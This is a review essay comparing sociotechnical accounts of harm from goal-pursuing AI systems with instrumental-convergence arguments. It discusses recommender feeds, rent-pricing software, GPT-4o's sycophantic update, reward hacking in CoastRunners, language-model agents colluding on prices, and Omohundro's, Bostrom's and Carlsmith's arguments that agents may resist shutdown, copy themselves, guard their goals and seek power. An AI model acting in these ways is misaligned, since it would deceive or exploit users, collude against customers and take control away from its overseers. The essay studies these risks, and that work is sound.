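# Why persistent goal pursuit is dangerous: sociotechnical harm accounts and instrumental-convergence arguments compared

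## Goals, agents and the two explanations of harm

An AI system pursues a goal persistently when it acts toward an objective over many steps, choosing each step in light of the earlier ones. Two bodies of research give different explanations of how such a system can do harm. For example, a social media company might set its feed recommender, the program that picks which posts a user sees next, to increase the number of visits. On the sociotechnical account, the program does harm because the number of visits doesn't measure users' sleep, their mood or the truth of what they read, and the company has little reason to consider these things because it earns more when visits rise. On the instrumental-convergence account, the danger begins when the program can plan well enough to work out that it will increase visits further if it stays in operation, gains computing power and keeps engineers from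 changing its target. The same means would help it achieve almost any other goal.

Both explanations could be true of the same program. The sociotechnical explanation can apply even to a crude system that doesn't understand its own situation, because such a system can wear its users down if enough of them depend on it. The instrumental-convergence explanation requires a capable planner, but the planner's goal hardly matters. A planner that counted museum tickets would have much the same reasons to stay in operation as one with a different goal.

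### Objectives and goals

An objective is the quantity or condition that designers set a system to achieve, such as delivering as many parcels per shift as possible. Designers can seldom measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. A proxy can work well for years and then stop tracking what it stands for once somebody works hard at raising it. A school that drills its pupils on past papers may raise their marks faster than their understanding.

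Designers choose the objective they train an agent on, but the goal the agent learns may differ from it. A child who gets a sweet for every tidy room may come to like tidy rooms, or may come to like sweets and push the toys under the bed. Similarly, engineers who reward an AI system for high scores cannot tell from the score alone which goal, if any, the system has learned. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines goal-directedness by behaviour rather than by inner wants, as the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.

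An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Someone who dreams of sailing round the world wants a pay rise to buy a boat. The voyage is her final goal, and the pay rise is an instrumental one. Her neighbour also wants a pay rise, but hopes to use it to put three children through university.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. A recommender with a horizon of a single visit shows the post most likely to hold the user's attention now. With a horizon of a year, it might do better by turning the user into someone who visits more often. This kind of effect can occur even if nobody asked for a long-range planner. Chan and colleagues cite work by David Krueger and others on simple predictive algorithms that, depending on how they are trained, may shift users' interests instead of getting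 better at predicting them.

A limited objective scores only some quantities, but that doesn't mean it can ever be fully satisfied. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees can fully meet its goal, though that goal leaves out the gas bill and any damp in the house. The recommender's objective is also limited, but no number of visits satisfies it because one more always scores higher. If the company changed the target to a million visits a day, the program could reach it, but its objective would still leave out users' sleep. On the sociotechnical account, these omissions cause the harm, whether or not the target has a ceiling. Instrumental-convergence arguments are most intuitive for goals where more is always better, and researchers dispute how far a reachable goal would remove the danger.

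### Utility and coherence

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, then add up the results. For an action *a*, this is EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*.

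Suppose a traveller values catching a flight at 100 points and missing it at 0, and subtracts 20 points for a taxi fare or 2 for a bus fare. The taxi gets her there in time with probability 0.95, the bus with probability 0.7. The taxi's expected score is 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 and the bus's is 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68, so she takes the taxi. If she valued catching the flight at only 50 points, the taxi would score 27.5 and the bus 33, so she would take the bus.

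The textbook picture of an AI agent is close to this traveller. Chan and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose rational agent selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose learning agent seeks to maximize numerical rewards over time. Most present-day agents, however, are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast quantities of text. Nobody writes a utility function into it, so researchers have to test whether its behaviour comes close to maximizing one.

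Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. A diner who picks soup over salad, salad over pie and pie over soup has no such ranking. Nor does a diner whose order depends on how the waiter words the question. Several theorems connect perfectly coherent choice with expected-utility maximization. But people fall well short of perfect coherence and still pursue careers, feuds and political campaigns for decades.

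### What makes a system an agent

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 AI agents, as they stood at the end of 2024, in the public *AI Agent Index*. They found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and did not try to supply one. Instead, they used four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, each a matter of degree: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Persistent goal pursuit mainly combines goal-directedness and long-term planning.

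Literature reviews illustrate how systems can be more or less agentic. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, which saves the user from choosing the relevant papers but also removes the opportunity to do so. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mere autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they are not agents in this sense because they act only inside the factory and affect only the product.

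According to Casper and colleagues, developers build most current agents by surrounding a general-purpose model with "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, store information and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. About half of the systems in the index first went into use in the second half of 2024.

### Where the two accounts come from

The sociotechnical account grew out of research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing, which began with harms that people could already document in health care, finance, policing and recommendations. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues gave the field part of its vocabulary by arguing that an algorithm and its social setting have to be studied as one system. The account also draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for the causes of accidents in the whole arrangement of machines, operators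 and managers, not just in the part that broke. Nancy Leveson did much to develop system safety, and Roel Dobbe has applied it to AI.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues asked this research community to anticipate harms from systems that were not yet in wide use. Their use of the word "agency" was contentious in that community. Daniel Leufer had described AI agency as a myth that hides the people behind the machine and their responsibility. Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible whatever the system does, but they defend the word, arguing that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

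The instrumental-convergence account began as reasoning about machines that nobody had built. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, described it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, the textbook author, has argued for a version of it within computer science. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved formal results about when optimal agents tend to seek power, where power means the ability to bring about many different outcomes.

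For a long time, the literature on sociotechnical harm had cases, while the literature on instrumental convergence had arguments. The two have become closer as developers have built agents that use tools to carry out long tasks, because both now have to explain this kind of system.

### How long agents now work unaided

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of this. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The group times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

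The latest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the headline figures from The Information, which are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best read as orders of magnitude. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that in February METR had put the task length for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

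METR states that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. A horizon of a week of human work therefore does not mean that the agent runs for a week, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The measure does capture persistence in one respect. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. The long tasks METR has in mind resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

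*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for machines than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. The estimated speed of growth is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

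The larger doubt concerns the kind of task. METR's earlier tasks were self-contained problems that a computer could mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the models did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

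Figures from inside the companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. At those rates, agents have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person roughly two hours, far short of a week. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses an 80% success threshold instead and estimates task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own upward adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. His threshold is stricter than METR's usual one, which explains part of the difference, but he still finds gaps of more than thirtyfold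 when he compares his results with METR-style estimates at 80%.

All of these figures measure how often agents succeed, which leaves a gap for the study of harm, because an agent can take several hundred steps before it fails. In METR's own tests, a run can continue until it reaches the testers' limit on time and on the amount of text processed. Outside the laboratory, how long an agent keeps going depends a good deal on whoever deploys it.

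### What a comparison has to settle

The two accounts can be compared on what they predict, how consistent an agent they assume, and what they give people reason to do.

The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when someone tries to intervene. Suppose the social media company's engineers decide to retire the recommender. The sociotechnical account is better supported if the only resistance comes from the sales department, and the instrumental-convergence account if the program copies itself to another server before they can shut it down.

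Consistency matters because gathering resources helps an agent achieve its goal only if it still has that goal when it uses them. A recommender that pursued visits on Monday and something else on Tuesday would be bad at carrying out such a plan, but it could still harm its users on both days.

A company that accepted the sociotechnical account would widen what it measures and give users or regulators a say over the target. One that accepted the instrumental-convergence account would first make sure it could switch the program off. A careful company might try to do both, but its budget would be limited and the measures might conflict.

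## The sociotechnical account: limited objectives acting on people and institutions

A program can do exactly what its designers asked and still leave many people worse off. Chan and colleagues' version of the sociotechnical account deals most directly with AI agents. System-safety engineers had already reached a similar view by studying plane crashes and hospital accidents.

### Four characteristics and the harms they make likelier

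Chan and colleagues identify three characteristics of agency besides goal-directedness: underspecification, directness of impact and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions change the world with no person in between. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. Chan and colleagues consider all four characteristics most significant in combination.

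A vaguer task gives the program a larger range of solutions to search, which is a good part of its commercial appeal. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled onlookers. But the larger range also includes solutions the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. In the racing game CoastRunners, a program trained by researchers to maximize its score left the course and circled, earning points without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A supervisor who approved every move would have stopped the boat, but a system with direct impact acts without that supervision.

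Chan and colleagues expect mostly slow harms. Systemic harms affect a whole society, and delayed harms appear long after their cause. Both can come from decisions that look trivial individually, such as adding a few dollars to a month's rent, and may be difficult to reverse by the time anyone adds up the effects.

Another expected harm is that people lose the ability to decide together how to run their community. Everybody can lose power gradually as one organisation after another hands a task to a program because it is cheaper, and no single handover seems worth opposing. Or power can become concentrated among what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives and investors who control the programs. In both cases citizens may be unable to learn why a decision was made, because a long plan makes sense only as a whole. Later writers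 have developed these ideas into theories of gradual disempowerment and accumulative catastrophe.

Chan and colleagues also allow for harms that nobody has identified yet, and here they mention instrumental goals such as gaining money or influence. They call the evidence for such goals early and warn against overstating it. The rest of their argument would hold even if no machine ever developed one. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an opinion piece, goes further, arguing that an AI system that obeys too well is more dangerous than one that rebels.

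### The hazard in the whole arrangement

System safety starts from accidents in which every component met its specification and the disaster came from the way the components interacted, a possibility that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) follows Nancy Leveson in defining a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its environment. A car's designers can't control ice on the road, but they have some control over whether the car lets its driver stop watching the road, so they should look for the hazard there.

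On this view, a reliable model can be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe's example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness, and officers may still use it to justify more patrols in neighbourhoods they already over-police. They then make more arrests there, and those arrests enter the next model's training data, where they seem to support the same forecast. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) similarly criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies even though one of its sections recommends a system-safety approach.

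Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, apply this thinking to two fatal crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Tesla's software failed to distinguish the white side of the lorry from the sky, and Uber's failed to identify a pedestrian who was not at a crossing. Raji and Dobbe argue that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so everyone should have expected such errors. The person in the driving seat was supposed to be the safeguard, but Tesla's design let drivers ignore the road for long stretches, and Uber's test driver was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of their drivers but rarely did.

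Raji and Dobbe report that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash. Dobbe's chapter gives the board's finding more exactly, with the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. A distracted driver is a part that failed, so the case is weaker evidence that accidents can happen without a part failing than Raji and Dobbe's version suggests. It is still good evidence that repairing the vision software would have left much of the danger in place.

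### From a proxy to a harm that nobody stops

The harm usually starts with something the objective leaves out. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients cost the system less than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to treatment, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from about 18% to 47%. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had explicitly worried about bias but still missed it in their choice of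 proxy.

This mistake became a social problem because of its scale. A doctor who confuses cost with need does some harm to her own patients, and a colleague may correct her. Health systems were using programs of this type for many millions of people, and every copy of a program makes the same mistake in the same direction. However, the program was hardly an agent, since it made a prediction and stopped. The case therefore shows what a bad proxy can do at scale but provides little evidence about persistent goal pursuit.

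People then adapt to the program. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and reactions. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 record what European political parties told the company afterwards. Staff of one party in Poland estimated that their posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to about 80% negative, because negative posts now reached more people. This is the parties' own account of their motives, but it illustrates a kind of harm that a study of the program alone would miss.

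The changed behaviour can feed back into the program. Regulators traced the worst of the US "flash crash" of May 2010 to an investment fund's selling program. The fund had set it to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a pace of 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them quickly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The exchange that hosted the trading disputed how much the sale contributed to the crash. But if the regulators were right, a program that only followed its target helped to cause a crash within about twenty minutes.

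An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Many systems have no equivalent. Dobbe argues that to keep a process safe, a controller, whether a person, a program or both, needs a goal that includes safety limits, the means to affect the process, a way to observe it and a workable model of how it behaves. The Dutch childcare-benefits administration met almost none of these requirements. Officials used a risk-classification system while wrongly accusing more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system could trigger action against a family, but it used illegitimate inputs and did not model how a false accusation affects a household. Families lost homes and ran up large debts before anyone with the power to intervene did so.

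Raji and Dobbe's third case went better because the doctors could refuse to use the AI system. A Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser that used IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead of clinical experience. The doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients, and the centre closed the programme.

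### When it pays to change a user's tastes

Planning over a longer period can add a reason to change people instead of serving them. Suppose a recommender gets 10 visits a week from a user if it leaves her tastes alone, but could instead steer her from gardening videos towards political quarrels. She finds the new posts tiresome and visits only 8 times in the first week, but then she forms a habit and visits 12 times in each later week. Over *T* weeks, leaving her alone yields 10*T* visits, and steering her yields 8 + 12(*T* − 1), or 12*T* − 4. Both yield 20 visits over two weeks, and steering yields more over any longer period. Over a year, it yields 620 visits, compared with 520 from leaving her alone.

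The same thing happens if the program has no end date but values each visit at a fraction *d* of a visit the week before. Leaving her tastes alone is then worth 10/(1 − *d*), while steering is worth 8 + 12*d*/(1 − *d*). Steering is worth more whenever *d* is more than one half, so the program would choose it even with fairly steep discounting. Neither calculation depends on whether the woman is glad of her new interest.

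The program doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because engineers often try two versions of a product on small groups of users and keep the one with the better figures. The version that leaves tastes alone would win a one-week trial by 10 visits to 8, but the version that steers them would win a four-week trial by 44 to 40. A company could therefore end up with a program that changes its users' tastes because a manager chose a longer trial, even if nobody intended it to.

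Chan and colleagues cite several papers showing that recommenders with long planning horizons have an incentive to change users' preferences, beliefs or moods. By 2023, YouTube, Meta and Spotify had deployed recommenders that learn from long-run rewards. The incentive means only that a recommender could score higher by changing users in these ways. It is much harder to find out whether a deployed recommender has done so, and Chan and colleagues describe measurement as an open problem.

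### Rent-setting software

Chan and colleagues give rent-setting software as an example of a systemic harm, and it has since become one of the best-studied cases. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The software's objective concerns the landlord's revenue and leaves out what tenants can afford. Many landlords in the same city use the same software, and RealPage trained it partly on their private data.

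Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected apartment buildings' rents and occupancy rates in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, and identified which management companies had adopted such software and when. They wanted to separate two effects. The software might help each landlord react faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that competing landlords would set if they were maximizing joint profits. Both effects would raise rents in a boom, but they can be told apart in a recession. Between 2008 and 2010, adopters charged lower rents than comparable buildings and filled more of their apartments, so the software did help landlords respond to the market, and some tenants gained from it.

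The evidence for joint pricing comes from neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same program. Adopters there charged more and had more empty apartments, which quick reactions alone wouldn't produce. A larger share of buildings using a rival program had no significant effect. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments, and tested which landlord behaviour best explained the rents. For users of the same software, the test favoured joint profit maximization over competition. It did not favour joint profit maximization between users of different software, or across the merged company after RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017.

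There is stronger evidence that coordination raises rents than there is for how much, because estimates of the cost to tenants differ a good deal. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate an average of $25 per apartment a month across 4.2 million apartments. They give the annual total as about $1.5 billion, although these figures multiply to $1.26 billion. Their slides on the same research give $53 a month. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise isolates the effect of coordination from the software's other effects on rents. It estimates $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by NLIHC, a US housing charity. PYMNTS carries an argument by Luke Froeb and others that the fixed number of apartments can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure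 is so small.

Its cause is also in dispute. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to RealPage's code, and say they can neither explain how the coordination arises nor judge whether it is legal. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) consider a possibility less incriminating for the landlords, that pooled information can change prices even among competing firms.

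The courts have not resolved the question either. RealPage settled with the US government in November 2025. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that the company accepted a monitor for three years and limits on its use of private data. The Justice Department's terms also require it to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between tenants and 41 landlords and managers. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the landlords deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the tenants' claims against RealPage continue.

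Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a lawyer who says the approval is "not the final word necessarily". Two weeks earlier, a court in North Carolina had refused to dismiss several states' claims against RealPage (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). In a separate case in the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

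### Language models that set prices

In the rent cases, landlords had chosen to share a supplier. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether separate AI agents would keep prices high without such a link. They had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own results, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

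The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. They wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars, and the researchers found that this concern contributed to the high prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected prices considerably. When the instructions added that a firm which undercuts its competitor usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper who wrote her instructions in good faith could therefore end up with an agent that raises prices because of an ordinary choice of words.

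Ryan Lin and colleagues extended the result, also in 2024, finding that language-model agents selling several goods divided the market, each concentrating on a different product. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a cruder case from a simulation of competing vending machines, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so this is weak evidence about what agents do under milder instructions.

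Simulated customers can't complain or call a regulator, and two sellers can coordinate more easily than twenty. The closest field evidence concerns older software. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who found that after stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose where two stations competed but not where a station had no competitor. If the software had only improved each station's pricing, we would expect the lone stations to have raised their prices too. Competition law mostly requires an agreement between people, so two programs could keep prices up without anyone breaking the law.

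### A chatbot trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, validated people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. That May, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes made together. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believed had weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

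The pre-release checks failed in a way that resembles the recommender trial. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so managers had only the testers' impression to weigh against the favourable results, and they relied on the results.

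This is the company's own account, and nobody has published a measurement of how much harm the update did. The update is still a clear example of a proxy that leaves something out, since people may approve of an answer that is bad for them. It also shows how quickly a company can end a harm when users can see it. Flattery is easy to spot and to mock on social media, but a tenant can't tell how much of her rent is due to an algorithm.

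### What experiments on social media feeds found

Recommenders are the most familiar example of the sociotechnical account, but the largest experiments on them found little effect on political attitudes. In the months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for randomly chosen users, in a study of more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that this changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but after three months had not detectably changed political polarization or knowledge. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 Facebook users and found no change in any of eight measures of attitude.

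Evidence on mood points to a small effect. In a trial reported in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some 35,000 people to stop using Facebook or Instagram, and one group stayed away for six weeks before the same election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. These effects are far smaller than the mental-health catastrophe described in some popular accounts, although a small average across billions of users could include many people who suffer badly.

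Other recent studies did find effects. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2025 that Twitter's engagement-based ranking promoted angry posts about political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Also in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. Increasing or reducing hostile political content for ten days shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change, but over a short period.

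A study of X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, may explain part of the conflict. In 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched to the chronological feed did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party. If lasting habits like these are common, an experiment that turns the algorithm off for long-standing users will find little effect, even if the algorithm affected them when they first used it.

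All these experiments are also limited because they change the feed for some users while politicians, publishers and friends keep posting as before. In such an experiment, the negative posts that the Polish party turned to would have reached both groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed their effect. This is a fair defence of the sociotechnical account, but it has a drawback, because it makes the alleged harm hard to detect in a randomized trial. The experiments give little support to the claim that feed algorithms quickly and directly make individuals more partisan. It remains plausible that the algorithms change what a whole society reads and writes, though the evidence for this is much thinner.

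### Who is responsible

The rent cases show why some critics fear that talk of machine agency hides human responsibility. If a tenant hears that "the algorithm" raised her rent, she may forget that a landlord chose the software, a manager accepted its recommendation and an investor took the money. Chan and colleagues reply by pointing to employment law, where an employer who carelessly hires a dangerous worker can be liable for what the worker does, even though nobody considers the worker a mere tool. They also cite a survey about fictional robots in which most people held the developers morally responsible.

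The RealPage litigation supports this reply to some extent, because the plaintiffs pursued the companies that used the software even though it recommended the rents. In a July 2026 filing about the property manager Willow Bridge, the Justice Department alleges that landlords understood the software's likely effect on their pricing. The Uber crash fits the reply less well, because the person nearest to the machine took the blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, though accident investigators had found serious fault with her employer.

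System safety has its own version of the problem. Dobbe adopts Leveson's lesson that blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But investigators who spread the causes of an accident over a whole organisation may leave a court with nobody to hold liable. Dobbe proposes deciding in advance who is responsible for keeping each safety limit, and protecting people who report faults. A company can then be held responsible for a limit it failed to keep, even if no single employee caused the accident. This seems right, but it works only if somebody assigned the duties before anything went wrong, and in many of the cases above nobody had.

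### Whether the account fits any harm

Kroll and colleagues use what they call an "intentionally broad" definition of an AI system, which includes data, software, staff, incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". It is difficult to imagine an accident that would fall outside such a system. The choice of cases makes this worse. Raji and Dobbe found weak oversight in systems that had already failed, but after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. They didn't look for companies with equally weak oversight whose systems never hurt anyone.

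The account can answer this objection only if its proponents specify, before the results are in, which quantity the objective omits, which people will adapt and which feedback loop will make things worse. Calder-Wang and Kim's study shows that this is possible. If rents had risen just as much in neighbourhoods full of rival software, or if occupancy had risen together with rents, the case for coordination through a shared program would have been much weaker. The Meta experiments counted against a popular theory of polarization because that theory also made a definite prediction.

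Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that explaining failures by "misalignment", a mismatch between a system's behaviour and what people intended, risks being empty in the same way as sociotechnical explanations. If researchers work out the intention only after the harm, almost any bad outcome will count as unintended. He proposes fixing the intended target beforehand and judging the system against it. System-safety engineers can do something similar by listing a system's hazardous states before its release. They would then have to accept that their analysis had failed to predict any later harm that was not on the list.

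## The instrumental-convergence account: the same means serve many ends

Proponents of the instrumental-convergence account claim they can predict some of a capable agent's behavior without knowing its goals. This is a bolder claim than those in a sociotechnical analysis, which starts from what a particular objective leaves out. It is also definite enough for critics to ask which agents the prediction covers and how often it should come true.

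### Drives, reasons and the digits of pi

Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, begins with a robot designed only to play chess well. Omohundro argued that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the danger to other people. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes this passage and lists the drives Omohundro expected: to improve itself, reason well, keep its utility function unchanged, avoid "counterfeit" utility (a high score without the real achievement), protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In Omohundro's view, an advanced system will have these drives even if nobody programs them in, unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

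Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. Most adults feel no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of almost everything else they want. Bostrom therefore wrote about reasons. His thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

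He named five such means. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists then. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because a future self with a different goal would work toward something else. Better reasoning helps the agent choose well, better technology lets it make more of what it wants from the same materials, and resources such as energy and matter are useful for nearly any project.

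The thesis becomes alarming when Bostrom combines it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, nobody can count on a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, to share the goals of wise people. In one of his examples, a machine's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. People might interfere with its work, and their bodies contain matter it could use. It might cooperate with them while that yielded more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits without them. On this view, the danger comes from indifference to people and requires no malice. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the subject, compares instrumental goals to a fuel stop, which drivers need wherever they are going.

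Bostrom attached several conditions to these claims. An agent without cheap technology may find that extra resources are not worth the investment, and an agent among equals may find that its competitors already own everything within reach. An agent may also deliberately change its own goal, for example so that others can trust its promises. Intelligence is not always worth maintaining either; the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after it fixes itself to a rock. Bostrom's most extreme prediction, expansion through the universe, concerns a superintelligence that faces no serious rival.

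### Six premises from capable agents to catastrophe

A reason to gather resources is a long way from the end of humanity. Joseph Carlsmith set out the steps in between in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and later revised them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic enough to matter.
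2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

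Carlsmith states each of the six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. Readers who differ only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%, while someone who gives every premise 50% gets less than 2%.

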